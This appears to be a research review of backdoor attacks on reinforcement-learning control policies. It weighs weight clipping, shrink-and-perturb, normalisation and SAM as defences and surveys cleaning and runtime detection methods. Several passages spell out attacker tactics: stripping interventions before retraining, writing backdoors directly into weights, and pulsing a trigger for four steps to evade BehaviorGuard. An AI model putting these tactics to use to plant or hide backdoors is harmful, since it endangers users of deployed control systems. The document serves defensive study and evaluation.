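The ranking does not support the explanation for shrink-and-perturb. The method shrinks every weight, yet the policies had a worse average rank than those without an intervention, perhaps because training restored the lost size and the fresh random weights added to it. Ma and colleagues reply that the backdoor's pathway is so small that a method can disrupt it without changing the overall size of the weights. They may be right, but the measurement cannot confirm it.

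Their evidence for unstable training comes from comparing attacked and clean runs without an intervention. In attacked runs, the gap between the highest and lowest values was 98.63 per cent wider for weight size, 19.16 per cent wider for effective rank (how many independent directions a layer's weights use), and 635.22 per cent wider for sharpness (how steeply the training loss curves around the current weights).

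In these figures, attacks go together with wider swings in sharpness, but the gap between extremes depends on only two values. The range also varies enormously between tasks. Sharpness ran from about −1.7 to 2.7 in one Hopper backdoor task and from about −25,800 to 36,400 in one Half Cheetah task. None of this shows that competition between two pathways caused clipping to make the swings worse.

Another measurement in the paper fits poorly with competition. For 64 states, one of them with a trigger, the researchers calculated the gradient, meaning the direction in which training would change the weights. They then compared each pair of gradients $g_i$ and $g_j$:

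$$\frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_j\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means that two states push the weights in the same direction, −1 means opposite directions, and 0 means that a small step for one leaves the other almost unaffected. In a case that Ma and colleagues call typical, the triggered state scored close to 0 against the ordinary states. This is consistent with separate pathways and suggests that, without an intervention, learning the backdoor and learning the task barely interfere with each other. Clipping might create interference by making both functions depend on the same weights, but Ma and colleagues show this comparison only for other interventions. In Atari agents with no backdoor, Elsayed and colleagues found less interference between states when they used clipping.

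### Large weights in backdoored image classifiers

Research on image classifiers also supports a link between backdoors and large weights. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) reports that units with larger weight norms (the combined size of the weights that feed a unit) contributed more to backdoor attacks. According to *Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation* (2024), backdoor units tend to connect strongly to backdoor units in the previous layer, while clean units hardly connect to them. This pattern resembles the small, separate pathway that Ma and colleagues describe.

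*Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2024) comes closer to the direct test that is missing for control policies. It measures a unit's role by removing it and recording how much the loss changes on the clean task and on the backdoor task. If removing a unit harms only the backdoor, that unit is causally part of the backdoor.

However, a unit can have a large norm without having any large individual weights. A unit with 64 weights of 0.15 has a norm of 1.2, and clipping to ±0.2 leaves it unchanged. A unit with one weight of 0.9 and 63 weights of 0.05 has a smaller norm, about 0.98, but clipping cuts its largest weight from 0.9 to 0.2. The classifier results therefore support the idea that backdoors collect in strong units, but are weaker evidence on whether limiting individual weights would affect those backdoors.

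### Illustration: one large weight against many small ones

An invented unit with nine inputs shows why clipping and shrinking can have different effects. One input carries the trigger signal through a weight of 0.9, and the other eight carry ordinary information through weights of 0.1. Suppose that when the attacker activates the trigger, the trigger input is +1 and the ordinary inputs are all −1. A positive weighted sum favours the target action, and a negative one favours the ordinary action.

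| State of the weights | Trigger's contribution | Task's contribution | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | +0.90 | −0.80 | +0.10 |
| After clipping to ±0.2 | +0.20 | −0.80 | −0.60 |
| After shrinking by 10 per cent | +0.81 | −0.72 | +0.09 |

Clipping reverses the outcome because it reduces only the large weight. Shrinking reduces both sides in proportion, so the trigger still outweighs the opposing inputs, and repeating it only makes the margin smaller. Only the random part of shrink-and-perturb could change the result. If each fresh weight has a typical size of 0.18 and is added at a tenth of its value, the noise in the sum is typically about 0.05, which would reverse a margin of 0.09 roughly one time in 20.

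The example assumes that the large weight belongs to the backdoor. In a finished policy it may belong to the task instead. Suppose that the task relies on the weight of 0.9 and the backdoor has formed from eight weights of 0.1:

| State of the weights | Trigger's contribution | Task's contribution | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | +0.80 | −0.90 | −0.10 |
| After clipping to ±0.2 | +0.80 | −0.20 | +0.60 |

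In this case, clipping makes a previously ineffective backdoor work. Clipping can therefore help either the attacker or the defender, depending on which one relies on large weights.

### The rise on the physics tasks

On Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker, clipping raised attack success for three of the four attacks in post-training injection. Competing pathways can explain how a backdoor recovers fully after clipping, which would leave attack success unchanged, but not why the backdoor would succeed more often than it would have without clipping.

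One possible reason, illustrated by the second version of the invented unit, is that clipping weakened the finished policy's ordinary responses, so the trigger had less to override. This fits the results across attacks, since those three attacks were also the ones under which benign performance fell. On the classic tasks, however, damage to the policy coincided with lower attack success. This difference may be partly because several target actions in those tasks are also what a competent policy would do, but nobody has tested this.

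The *UNIDOOR* paper suggests another reason. On its six classic and physics tasks, average attack success with one trigger was 0.870 when the attacker started from scratch and 0.745 when the attacker injected the backdoor after training. With several triggers, it was 0.840 and 0.688. Ma and colleagues attributed the weaker post-training results to the trained network's loss of plasticity, and proposed that attackers look for ways to restore it. Weight clipping is one way to do so, and by this reasoning it should help an attacker implant a backdoor in a finished policy, as it appears to have done on the physics tasks.

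The two papers therefore support opposite predictions. Clipping should raise attack success if lost plasticity is the attacker's main obstacle, but lower it if broken pathways matter more. Both effects could be present in proportions that vary by task, and the study contains no measurement that would predict their balance in a new task.

### Illustration: two triggers through the same limited weight

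A limit on the weights does not limit the signal that reaches the network, because the signal also depends on the size of the trigger. Two of the study's CartPole triggers show this. One sets the cart's velocity to 100, and the other sets the pole's angle to −0.42 radians. Suppose that each passes through a weight at the limit of 0.2, that the network receives the raw values, and that both readings were close to 0 beforehand. The sums change by

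$$0.2\times 100=20\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.2\times(-0.42)=-0.084$$

A tanh unit outputs 0.95 when its input sum is about 1.83. The velocity trigger would need a weight of only 0.018 to produce that output, and clipping to ±0.2 would leave such a weight unchanged. A range check on the velocity reading would be a more natural defence against this trigger than a limit on weights. The angle trigger would need a weight of about 4.4 to have the same effect on one unit, which clipping prevents.

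It does not rule out a backdoor that uses the angle, because many small changes can add up. Consider a CartPole network with two hidden layers of 64 units, every weight at ±0.2 with the most favourable sign, and all other inputs at 0. The calculation goes layer by layer:

1. Each unit in the first hidden layer changes its output by about 0.084.
2. Each unit in the second hidden layer receives 64 such changes through weights of 0.2, a total of about 1.07, and tanh reduces this to 0.79.
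3. Each action score receives 64 changes of 0.79 through weights of 0.2, a total of about 10.1, upwards for one action and downwards for the other.

The two scores are about 20 points apart, which makes one action practically certain. The limit allows a network this perfectly aligned, although real training would not produce one.

### Why the smoothness theorem is not a guarantee

Elsayed and colleagues prove that a clipped network is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a change in its input can change its output by at most a fixed multiple k:

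$$\lVert f(x_1)-f(x_2)\rVert_1\le k\,\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert_1$$

The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. The proof multiplies the largest possible amplification of each layer. If no weight exceeds c, changing one input by 1 changes each of the m units in the next layer by at most c, and so changes their total by at most cm. Tanh never enlarges a difference. For L layers with $m_1,\dots,m_L$ units, this gives

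$$k\le c^L\,m_1m_2\cdots m_L$$

For the CartPole network with c = 0.2, the bound is 0.2³ × 64 × 64 × 2, or about 65.5. The angle trigger could therefore change the two action scores by up to 27.5 in total, which is more than enough to reverse a decision. For the velocity trigger, the same calculation gives a limit of over 6,500, although every score in this network must lie between −12.8 and 12.8.

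A tanh network with finite weights is Lipschitz even without clipping, but clipping bounds its Lipschitz constant throughout training, whatever the data. Elsayed and colleagues wanted smoother networks and smaller policy changes, and the theorem serves that purpose. It does not determine which inputs the network will respond to, so a policy can satisfy the bound and still contain a working backdoor.

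A limit tight enough to exclude the trigger would probably also stop the policy from keeping the pole up. A CartPole episode ends when the pole leans more than about 0.21 radians, half the size of the trigger's false angle of −0.42, so the policy has to respond to real leans smaller than that. A network too smooth to react to the trigger would probably be too smooth to react to those leans.

Some backdoor defences for image classifiers use Lipschitz constants to choose which parts of a network to remove, whereas clipping imposes the same limit everywhere. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (2022) estimates an upper bound on the constant of each channel, a group of weights that detects one feature. It removes channels with unusually high bounds, because channels that react strongly to a trigger usually have high constants. *BAN* (2024) cautions that these constants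 are hard to estimate from data, that the estimates are usually too high, and that the link between a channel's constant and the whole network's remains unclear.

Classifiers can be provably protected against backdoors, but this takes more than a weight limit. *RAB* (2020) adds random noise in a procedure called smoothing. It guarantees that the classifier makes the same prediction as a smoothed classifier trained without the trigger, if the trigger is below a certain size. *CRFL* (2021), which covers models that many participants train jointly, limits the overall size of the weights and adds noise to them. Its guarantee also depends on the magnitude of the backdoor. An attacker who can write a velocity of 100 into the state of a cart that normally moves at about 1 would probably exceed such limits.

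## Attackers who remove or combine the interventions

An attacker who controls the post-training run can leave out clipping without any drawback, and on most tasks this makes the attack work better. In the 2026 study, backdoors that clipping had suppressed on the robots also returned when SAM and a normalisation method were added to the training. Other attackers write the backdoor directly into the weights, so there are no training updates for an intervention to act on.

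### Which interventions an attacker can remove

Weight clipping is an instruction in the training program. Someone who downloads a finished policy receives only its weights and network structure, and any further training uses their own program, which clips weights only if they write it to. Ma and colleagues accept that an attacker can drop clipping or ReDo with negligible effect on the policy's performance in further training. They do not mention shrink-and-perturb here, but the same should apply, since it is also only an instruction in the training program.

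The researchers consider spectral normalisation and layer normalisation generally infeasible to remove, because the policy would lose much of its performance or fail completely. Both are part of the network's computation, and the policy learned its task with them in place. However, the researchers report no experiment removing an intervention, and evidence from elsewhere suggests that removal is easier than they assume.

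Spectral normalisation divides a layer's weight matrix W by its largest singular value σ(W), which measures how strongly the layer can amplify an input:

$$W_{\text{used}}=\frac{W}{\sigma(W)}$$

Once training stops, $W_{\text{used}}$ is fixed, so storing its values as ordinary weights and dropping the division leaves every action of the policy unchanged. PyTorch, the software library that the study used, has a standard function that can remove a constraint this way and keep the layer's current values, *torch.nn.utils.parametrize.remove_parametrizations*, and another specifically for spectral normalisation, *torch.nn.utils.remove_spectral_norm*. The policy might still deteriorate if it then trained without the constraint.

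Layer normalisation is harder to remove, because it rescales a layer's signals by their own mean μ and spread σ, which differ for every input:

$$\text{LN}(x)=\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

Here γ and β are learned constants. No fixed set of weights can reproduce this calculation exactly. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed the normalisation from GPT-2, an older family of language models. Removing it all at once broke the models beyond repair, which supports the view of Ma and colleagues. Removing it step by step, with further training in between, did little damage. In the largest model, the prediction error (cross-entropy loss) on held-out text was 2.51, against 2.48 for a copy that had the same amount of further training and kept its normalisation. Nobody has reported the same test on a control policy, but an attacker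 who injects a backdoor by further training is already training the policy, and could try to remove the normalisation at the same time.

### Whether an attacker would leave clipping on

Ma and colleagues argue that an attacker has a reason to keep the provider's interventions, or even to add more, to preserve benign performance. But in their own results, clipping lowered both average benign performance and average attack success, so an attacker who kept it would usually do worse on both aims.

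The harmonic mean from the *UNIDOOR* paper is a poor score for a defence but a reasonable one for an attacker's choice. The table applies it to the family averages for post-training injection, so the values are approximate.

| Family | No intervention | Clipping | Shrink-and-perturb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic control | 0.848 | 0.713 | 0.841 |
| Physics control | 0.379 | 0.419 | 0.326 |
| Simulated robots | 0.287 | 0.163 | 0.179 |

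By this score, an attacker would switch off both methods on the classic tasks and the robots. They would keep clipping only on the physics tasks, because it raised attack success there. The choice for the robots is the same with the lower baseline from the paper's other table, which gives a score of 0.251 without an intervention.

An attacker can also train the policy both ways and release the better result. The attacker's score is then

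$$\max(\text{score without clipping},\ \text{score with clipping})$$

An attacker who tests the policy with and without clipping can keep the higher score, which is never lower than the score without clipping. Clipping therefore gives no protection against this attacker, and on some tasks it gives them an extra option.

Ma and colleagues argue more convincingly that attackers have not known that these interventions affect backdoors. An attacker who reuses a provider's training code might leave clipping on by default. But this protection depends on attackers not knowing about the effect, which the 2026 paper has now published.

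Clipping is harder to avoid in from-scratch injection if the provider runs the training and the attacker can only alter transitions, but it hardly lowered attack success in from-scratch injection. *BehaviorGuard* assumes that the attacker fully controls the training process, the data and the rewards, and that the defender receives only the final policy. The defender then cannot rely on anything that happens during training.

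### Clipping with layer normalisation

Ma and colleagues tested five combinations of interventions. None included shrink-and-perturb, so the evidence on combinations covers only clipping and the other methods. The table compares post-training results for four combinations with those for single interventions. The fifth, weight decay with layer normalisation, gave almost the same results as layer normalisation alone.

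| Setting | Attack success: classic | Physics | Robots | Benign performance: classic | Physics | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.736 | 0.234 | 0.178 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.745 |
| Clipping | 0.604 | 0.276 | 0.096 | 0.871 | 0.873 | 0.544 |
| Layer normalisation | 0.729 | 0.178 | 0.125 | 0.912 | 1.000 | 0.568 |
| Clipping + layer normalisation | 0.716 | 0.149 | 0.165 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 0.680 |
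| SAM | 0.684 | 0.295 | 0.326 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.814 |
| SAM + layer normalisation + ReDo | 0.715 | 0.229 | 0.368 | 0.942 | 1.000 | 0.724 |
| SAM + clipping + layer normalisation | 0.740 | 0.207 | 0.417 | 0.932 | 1.000 | 0.816 |
| SAM + clipping + spectral normalisation | 0.694 | 0.237 | 0.418 | 0.994 | 0.953 | 0.915 |

Clipping and layer normalisation each lowered attack success on the robots. If their effects added up, the combination would have brought it down to

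$$0.178-0.082-0.053=0.043$$

The measured rate was 0.165, close to the rate with no intervention. Most of the reduction from clipping also disappeared on the classic tasks. On the physics tasks, the combination did better than either method alone. Attack success fell to 0.149, below the 0.220 expected from adding the two effects.

Ma and colleagues conclude that this combination mitigates attacks less than either of its parts, partly because they count a loss of benign performance as mitigation. With each control task weighted equally, layer normalisation alone lowered attack success by 0.033 and benign performance by 0.098, while the combination lowered them by 0.032 and 0.027. The combination therefore gave the policy's owner about the same small protection with a much smaller loss of benign performance, although an attacker could still leave the clipping out.

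Layer normalisation may weaken the effect of clipping because it cancels changes of scale. If every weight and bias in a layer is halved, so are the mean and spread of the layer's signals, and the normalised output stays practically the same. Clipping does not shrink all weights equally, so some of its effect would remain. The study did not test this explanation.

### Combinations that include SAM

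On the robots, combining SAM with clipping and either layer or spectral normalisation raised attack success from 0.178 to about 0.42. Benign performance also rose, to 0.816 with layer normalisation and 0.915 with spectral normalisation. This is the worst outcome in the study for a user, because the backdoor works more often and the policy looks more reliable.

The rise came mainly from two of the four attacks, UNIDOOR and TrojDRL. UNIDOOR's success rate on the robots rose from 0.034 with clipping alone, one of the best results for the defender, to 0.620 with clipping, spectral normalisation and SAM together. TrojDRL's rose from 0.344 with no intervention to 0.916 with all three. BadRL's stayed below 0.05, and SleeperNets' hardly changed.

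The largest change was on Half Cheetah. Without an intervention, TrojDRL never produced the target action, and the policy kept only 0.340 of its benign performance. With clipping, spectral normalisation and SAM, attack success was 0.906 and benign performance was 1.000. UNIDOOR's success rate rose from 0.004 to 0.767, also with benign performance of 1.000. Each case had only three seeds, but changes this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

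SAM probably accounts for most of the effect. On its own, it raised attack success on the robots to 0.326, more than half of the total rise. The rest could come from clipping, the normalisation method or chance. The five combinations do not include runs of SAM with each method individually, so they cannot separate these explanations. The combination of SAM, layer normalisation and ReDo reached 0.368 without clipping.

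Ma and colleagues write that combining interventions tends to amplify backdoor threats, but their results show this only for the robots. On the classic tasks, the SAM combinations had attack success rates close to those without an intervention, and on the physics tasks their rates were lower than with SAM alone. The effect was also limited to post-training injection. With from-scratch injection, the two combinations of SAM with clipping had rates of 0.586 and 0.606 on the robots, compared with 0.595 without an intervention.

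The researchers also propose a way to predict which combinations are dangerous. They describe each intervention by its average ranks for weight size, effective rank and sharpness, then score a combination by adding up the distances between each pair of its interventions. The three SAM combinations score 9.43, 17.42 and 18.64. Their attack success rates on the robots rise in the same order, at 0.368, 0.417 and 0.418, but there are only three points, and the last two rates are practically equal. The score does not predict the order on the physics tasks, where the rates are 0.229, 0.207 and 0.237, or on the classic tasks, where they are 0.715, 0.740 and 0.694.

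### Why clearing weights can make room for a backdoor

An attacker who adds a backdoor to a finished policy has to overcome what the policy has already learned. Clipping, shrinking or resetting weights weakens the effect of that earlier training, which makes it easier for the network to learn both new behaviour the owner wants and an attacker's backdoor.

Ma and colleagues call this role the "Sweeper". In their account, a normalisation method then spreads the backdoor over more of the network, and SAM helps training find weights at which small changes do little harm to both the backdoor and the ordinary skill. *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (2024) reports a related effect in image classifiers, where training with SAM made backdoors more resistant to pruning, the removal of selected units.

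A theorem in the 2026 paper supports the part about SAM. It considers how far one triggered state moves the weights in the direction that builds the backdoor. Compared with ordinary training, SAM multiplies that influence by

$$1+\frac{\rho\,\lambda_b\,\lVert r\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^3}$$

Here g is the gradient for the whole batch of states, and r is the part of g outside the backdoor direction. $\lambda_b$ measures how sharply the loss curves in the backdoor direction, and ρ is the size of the weight change that SAM guards against. With ρ = 0.01 and invented values of $\lambda_b$ = 10, ‖g‖ = 1 and ‖r‖ = 0.8, the factor is 1.064, an increase of about 6 per cent in one update.

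The factor is above 1 because the theorem assumes that $\lambda_b$ is positive. The algebra is not specific to backdoors, so SAM would also amplify a direction that serves the ordinary task if it met the same conditions. The backdoor gains an advantage only if its direction is more sharply curved than the task's. The theorem describes an early phase, before the network has fully learned the backdoor and while the ordinary task still contributes to the gradient. It does not distinguish between from-scratch and post-training injection, so it does not explain why SAM left average attack success almost unchanged in the from-scratch case, at 0.639 against 0.644.

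The results for clipping only partly fit the "Sweeper" account. On the physics tasks, clipping alone raised attack success, consistent with the account, but the combinations of clipping and a normalisation method with SAM had lower rates than SAM alone. On the robots, the pattern was reversed. Clearing weights may make room for a backdoor in some policies, but the account does not predict which ones.

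### Attacks on the training code and on finished weights

Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, describe two attacks that do not require control of the training run. One, TrojanentRL, hides in the software component that stores transitions. If the owner retrains the policy from scratch with the same component, the new policy acquires the backdoor too. The owner's clipping would stay on during this attack, so the closest evidence of what clipping would do comes from the from-scratch results, which showed a small effect. In six Atari games, the policies took the target action in 23 to 100 per cent of cases when the trigger was present.

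The other attack, InfrectroRL, writes a backdoor directly into the weights of a finished policy. It needs no training data and takes minutes of computing instead of hours or days. In the same six games, Vyas and colleagues measured attack success rates of 99.25 to 100 per cent. Without the trigger, the altered policies kept 85 to 100 per cent of a clean policy's performance. The backdoor also withstood two existing defences.

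Weight clipping and shrink-and-perturb act during training updates. This attack involves no training updates, so neither defence would run. Clipping during the provider's original training would not help either, because the attacker does not have to keep the weights within the provider's limit afterwards.

A defender could still clip the altered policy after receiving it, but Vyas and colleagues did not test this. The nearest evidence comes from image classifiers. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2021) reports that backdoors written directly into a classifier's weights still worked at least 86 per cent of the time after clipping that lowered accuracy by 5 per cent, and at least 98 per cent of the time after random noise that lowered it by the same amount. Those tests did not include further training on clean data or shrinking the weights, and clipping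 may reduce a control policy's performance more or less than it reduces a classifier's accuracy.

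## Cleaning a policy that already carries a backdoor

There appears to be no published test of weight clipping or shrink-and-perturb on a policy that already carries a backdoor, as a downloaded policy might. Researchers have tested three other approaches. Further training on clean data repaired nearly all of the damage in some tests and almost none in others. Methods that reconstruct the trigger before retraining usually restored most of the lost performance, as did some defences that act while the policy runs, without changing its weights.

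### Clipping or shrinking a finished policy

Either method may be worth trying after an attack because both act on the weights directly. Further training changes the weights according to the states in the training data, and clean data do not contain the trigger. Clipping reduces a large weight whether or not any clean state depends on it. Clean training afterwards could then restore the policy's performance on its normal task.

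However, an attacker can prepare for clipping by training the backdoor under a weight limit. If that limit is ±0.2, clipping at ±0.2 leaves the policy unchanged. The defender would need a tighter limit, which would also clip more of the weights that the ordinary task uses.

A backdoor can still do severe damage when the policy is trained with a constraint on its weights. Chen and colleagues, who developed the BIRD defence, trained backdoored policies for the video game Space Invaders with a penalty on the overall size of the weights. These policies scored 582 on average without the trigger and 170 with it, a loss of about 71 per cent. Backdoored policies trained without the penalty lost about 97 per cent, so the penalty probably weakened the backdoor.

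Shrink-and-perturb changes every weight, so an attacker cannot avoid it by keeping weights small. But shrinking roughly preserves the proportions between weights, including the weights that encode the backdoor. If clean training then enlarges weights that the backdoor shares with the ordinary task, the backdoor could regain strength as task performance recovers.

### Further training on clean data

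*BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) tested further training in four two-player games between simulated robots. The opponent triggers the backdoor by its behaviour, such as standing still for a while, and the victim then plays to lose. The victim's network has memory, so the effect continues after the opponent starts moving again.

The researchers trained each backdoored policy for 200 more epochs (passes through the data) on 1,000 normal episodes, then tested it in 1,000 games. The last column of the table gives the share of the lost win rate that each policy recovered.

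| Game | Win rate without trigger | With trigger | With trigger, after further training | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (four-legged robots) | 49.9% | 23.8% | 39.0% | 58% |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 47.1% | 9.9% | 5.0% | −13% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.9% | 17.0% | 23.8% | 21% |
| Sumo | 28.1% | 10.9% | 22.5% | 67% |

Another 500 epochs changed the win rates by no more than about 1 per cent. Wang and colleagues suggest that further training improves the winning behaviour without erasing the losing one, because the trigger seldom occurs in normal games. They attribute the worse result in the humanoid race to overfitting. They report results after the further training only for games with the trigger, so the effect of that training on performance in normal games is unknown.

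In the 2026 study, Ma and colleagues found nearly perpendicular gradients, which suggest another reason. If clean and triggered states pull the weights in unrelated directions, the policy could improve at its task for a long time with little effect on the backdoor, although many small steps can still add up and damage the backdoor.

Two later papers repeated the test against the same attack on three of these games. The table gives the win rate with the trigger, before and after further training.

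| Game | Wang and colleagues | BIRD paper | *BehaviorGuard* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (four-legged robots) | 23.8% → 39.0% | 22.5% → 21.5% | 18.8% → 37.4% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 17.0% → 23.8% | 16.5% → 18.4% | 18.3% → 27.7% |
| Sumo | 10.9% → 22.5% | 11.2% → 12.5% | 15.9% → 27.8% |

The disagreement is even larger on the video game Breakout. Further training raised the score with the trigger present only from 8 to 11 in the BIRD paper, but from 33 to 309 in *BehaviorGuard*. Without the trigger, the policies scored 298 and 445 respectively. Differences in the amount of training or its settings might explain this, but neither paper investigates the cause.

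Further training sometimes harmed ordinary play more when it removed more of the backdoor. *BehaviorGuard* reports that the win rate without the trigger fell from 48.7 to 37.3 per cent in You Shall Not Pass and from 33.0 to 27.2 per cent in Sumo. In the BIRD paper, where the backdoor barely weakened, neither win rate fell. Breakout is an exception, as *BehaviorGuard* reports a large recovery there with almost no loss in ordinary play.

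*UNIDOOR* reports the tests closest to the tasks in the 2026 study. Ma and colleagues trained backdoored policies for another 1 million steps on Acrobot and 5 million on Pendulum. Ordinary fine-tuning, with the same settings as the original training, gradually lowered the attack success rate but did not eliminate the backdoor. It hardly affected benign performance.

They also tried super-fine-tuning, a method from image classification that repeatedly changes the learning rate during training. Benign performance dropped sharply and stayed low. The effect on the backdoor is less clear. According to the paper's discussion, attack success fell faster than with ordinary fine-tuning, but according to the appendix, there was faster forgetting but a smaller reduction in one set of results. The paper shows the results only as curves, without final values.

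The lasting damage suggests that clipping or shrinking a finished policy can be risky. An image classifier trains on the same pictures before and after a disturbance, but a control policy collects its own data. A lander that can no longer fly mostly crashes, so it may have few good flights to learn from. The single clip that helped an image classifier in the work of Elsayed and colleagues may therefore be riskier for a control policy.

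If researchers clip a policy and then train it on clean data, any fall in attack success could come from the training alone. To test whether clipping helps remove the backdoor, they would need to compare the policy with an unclipped copy that receives the same training.

### Reconstructing the trigger before retraining

A defender who knew the trigger could insert it into training states and reward the policy for still doing its ordinary task, so that the policy would learn to ignore the trigger. Several defences therefore try to find the trigger first.

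*PolicyCleanse* (2022) removes backdoors from policies that play competitive games. It trains an opponent to search for behaviour that makes the suspect policy fail, and records the resulting games. It then replaces the policy's actions in those records with the actions that lead to the highest future reward, and retrains the policy on the edited records. A defender who has a clean policy for the same game can use its actions as the replacements.

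BIRD covers single-player tasks as well. It relies on the value network, a second network that estimates how much reward will follow from a state. PPO trains such a network alongside the policy, and the attacker's false rewards teach it to overrate triggered states. The method has four steps:

1. Search for a small change to the state that maximises the estimated value. This change is the reconstructed trigger.
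2. Add it to the clean environment and measure the real reward. If the reward falls by at least 90 per cent of the largest difference possible in that environment, treat the policy as backdoored.
3. Find the 10 to 30 units that respond most strongly to the reconstructed trigger, and set their weights to zero.
4. Retrain the policy with the reconstructed trigger present in some states, using real rewards. Limit how far its actions in clean states can move from the original ones.

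The table compares BIRD with further clean training. Each score is an average over five backdoored policies, and the last two rows show win rates.

| Game | No trigger: before | No trigger: after BIRD | Trigger: before | Trigger: after further training | Trigger: after BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 298 | 320 | 8 | 11 | 269 |
| Space Invaders | 610 | 529 | 19 | 21 | 543 |
| Qbert | 13,488 | 13,389 | 150 | 173 | 12,694 |
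| Seaquest | 1,719 | 1,741 | 146 | 159 | 1,686 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 52.8% | 48.2% | 16.5% | 18.4% | 46.7% |
| Run to Goal (four-legged robots) | 49.7% | 44.2% | 22.5% | 21.5% | 43.1% |

BIRD recovered most of the lost performance in every game. The largest relative drops in ordinary performance were 13 per cent in Space Invaders and 11 per cent in Run to Goal.

Of the methods tested, setting units to zero is the closest to clipping or shrinking a finished control policy. With the real trigger present, the win rate in You Shall Not Pass was 46.7 per cent with this step and 29.5 per cent without it. In a cooperative combat game, it was 90.7 per cent with the step and 6.7 per cent without it. Chen and colleagues explain that the reconstructed trigger is rarely an exact copy of the real one. Retraining alone teaches the policy to ignore the reconstructed trigger, but the real one may still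 work. Both triggers activate many of the same units, so setting those units to zero weakens both.

This result supports changing weights after an attack, but only when the defender has some idea where the backdoor is. BIRD selects units by their response to a reconstructed trigger, whereas clipping selects weights by size and shrink-and-perturb changes all of them. Resetting the same number of units also erases a larger share of a small network. The Lunar Lander policy in the 2026 study has only 128 hidden units, so resetting 10 to 30 would erase between 8 and 23 per cent of them.

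BIRD also worked against the Space Invaders policies whose attacker had penalised large weights. It raised their score with the trigger from 170 to 512 and lowered their score without it from 582 to 563. Searching for the units a trigger activates evidently still works when the attacker has constrained the weights, whereas a fixed clipping limit might leave those weights unchanged.

BIRD could be difficult to use on a downloaded control policy. The attacker may publish the policy without its value network, or attach a clean one that does not assign the trigger too high a value. Chen and colleagues discuss extensions for both situations. The search is also designed for image-like inputs scaled between 0 and 1, with triggers that form small, dense patches. The triggers in the 2026 study instead set a single reading to a chosen value, such as a cart velocity of 100, so the search would need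 different limits.

SHINE, a 2024 method, also reconstructs the trigger and then retrains the policy. In *BehaviorGuard*'s tests, it raised the Breakout score with the trigger present from 33 to 571. The original policy scored 445 without the trigger, so the retraining apparently improved the policy's play as well as removing the backdoor. SHINE took 6.75 hours in total, compared with 1.32 hours for BIRD.

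Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Plan2Cleanse*, ran SHINE's official code for Atari games and corresponded with its first author, but could not reproduce the published performance.

Both methods also do worse when the attacker hides the usual signs of a backdoor. *BehaviorGuard* measured recovery on a scale where 1 means the policy performs as well with the trigger as it normally does without it. BIRD scored 0.883 and SHINE 1.074 against ordinary attacks, but they scored 0.641 and 0.722 against an attack that kept its false rewards within limits. The value network is less likely to overrate a triggered state if the rewards there look normal.

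### Defences that leave the weights alone

Some defences act only while the policy runs. They do not risk damaging the weights, but the backdoor stays in the policy, so the defence has to stay on.

Plan2Cleanse searches a simulator for triggers, which are opponent behaviours or image patches that make the policy fail. During use, it checks whether the opponent's behaviour or the image matches a trigger it found. When it detects a match, it simulates several actions a few steps ahead and replaces the policy's choice with the most promising one. The defender needs a simulator and must be able to query the policy, but does not need its weights or any clean data.

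In the humanoid race, Plan2Cleanse raised the win rate with the trigger present from 34.7 to 53.3 per cent. A policy with no backdoor won 47.0 per cent of races, so part of the gain probably comes from the extra planning rather than from stopping the attack. In the race between four-legged robots, Plan2Cleanse won 31.3 per cent, compared with 40.3 per cent for PolicyCleanse. It left the clean scores in Pong and Breakout unchanged because it found no trigger.

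The main drawback is computation. Replacing one action in the robot games takes about 2,000 simulated steps. In a simpler mobile-network simulation, the researchers needed 50 simulated steps, and choosing an action took 26 milliseconds on average. The search can also miss a trigger. In the mobile-network simulation, the search found a working trigger in 94 per cent of attempts when the policy responded readily, but in 74 per cent when the policy rarely responded.

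*BehaviorGuard* looks for unusual action probabilities instead of a trigger. For each of the K actions, it records the mean m and standard deviation s of the policy's probability during clean runs. At every later step, it measures how many standard deviations each action's current probability p lies from its mean, and combines these distances z into a drift score:

$$\text{drift}=\frac{z_1^2+z_2^2+\dots+z_K^2}{2},\qquad z_k=\frac{p_k-m_k}{s_k}$$

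The method adds a small constant to each s to prevent division by zero. If the score stays above a threshold for five steps in a row, the method then has a 50 per cent chance at each step of replacing the policy's action with the usual action for that moment in an episode. The defender needs the action probabilities and records of normal behaviour, but does not retrain the policy.

With this defence, the triggered Breakout score rose from 33 to 518, and the win rate in Run to Goal rose from 18.8 to 49.7 per cent. Scores without the trigger hardly fell in any of the nine test settings. Calibration took about 19 minutes. Running 1,000 episodes took 16.2 minutes with the defence and 13.8 without it.

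Waiting for five suspicious steps leaves the policy exposed to the kind of attack in the 2026 study, where a single altered reading is enough. An attacker who activates the trigger for four steps at a time could avoid the intervention, and four wrong engine burns close to the ground might crash a lander.

The method also assumes that a backdoor slightly shifts the policy's behaviour even when there is no trigger. Vyas and colleagues show that, for backdoors written directly into the weights, smaller weights on the backdoor's path make the change in ordinary performance harder to detect. *BehaviorGuard* lists attackers who deliberately minimise this shift as a topic for future work. It also lists continuous actions as future work for the intervention, although its tests include continuous robot games.

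*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) looks for backdoors using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a measure of uncertainty with each prediction. The model is trained on states and actions from clean runs of the suspect policy. During use, a combination of state and action unlike those in the clean runs produces high uncertainty, which the method treats as a sign of a backdoor. Because the model normally takes whole episodes as input, the method inserts the current step into stored episodes and combines the resulting uncertainties. The method needs a clean environment but not the policy's weights.

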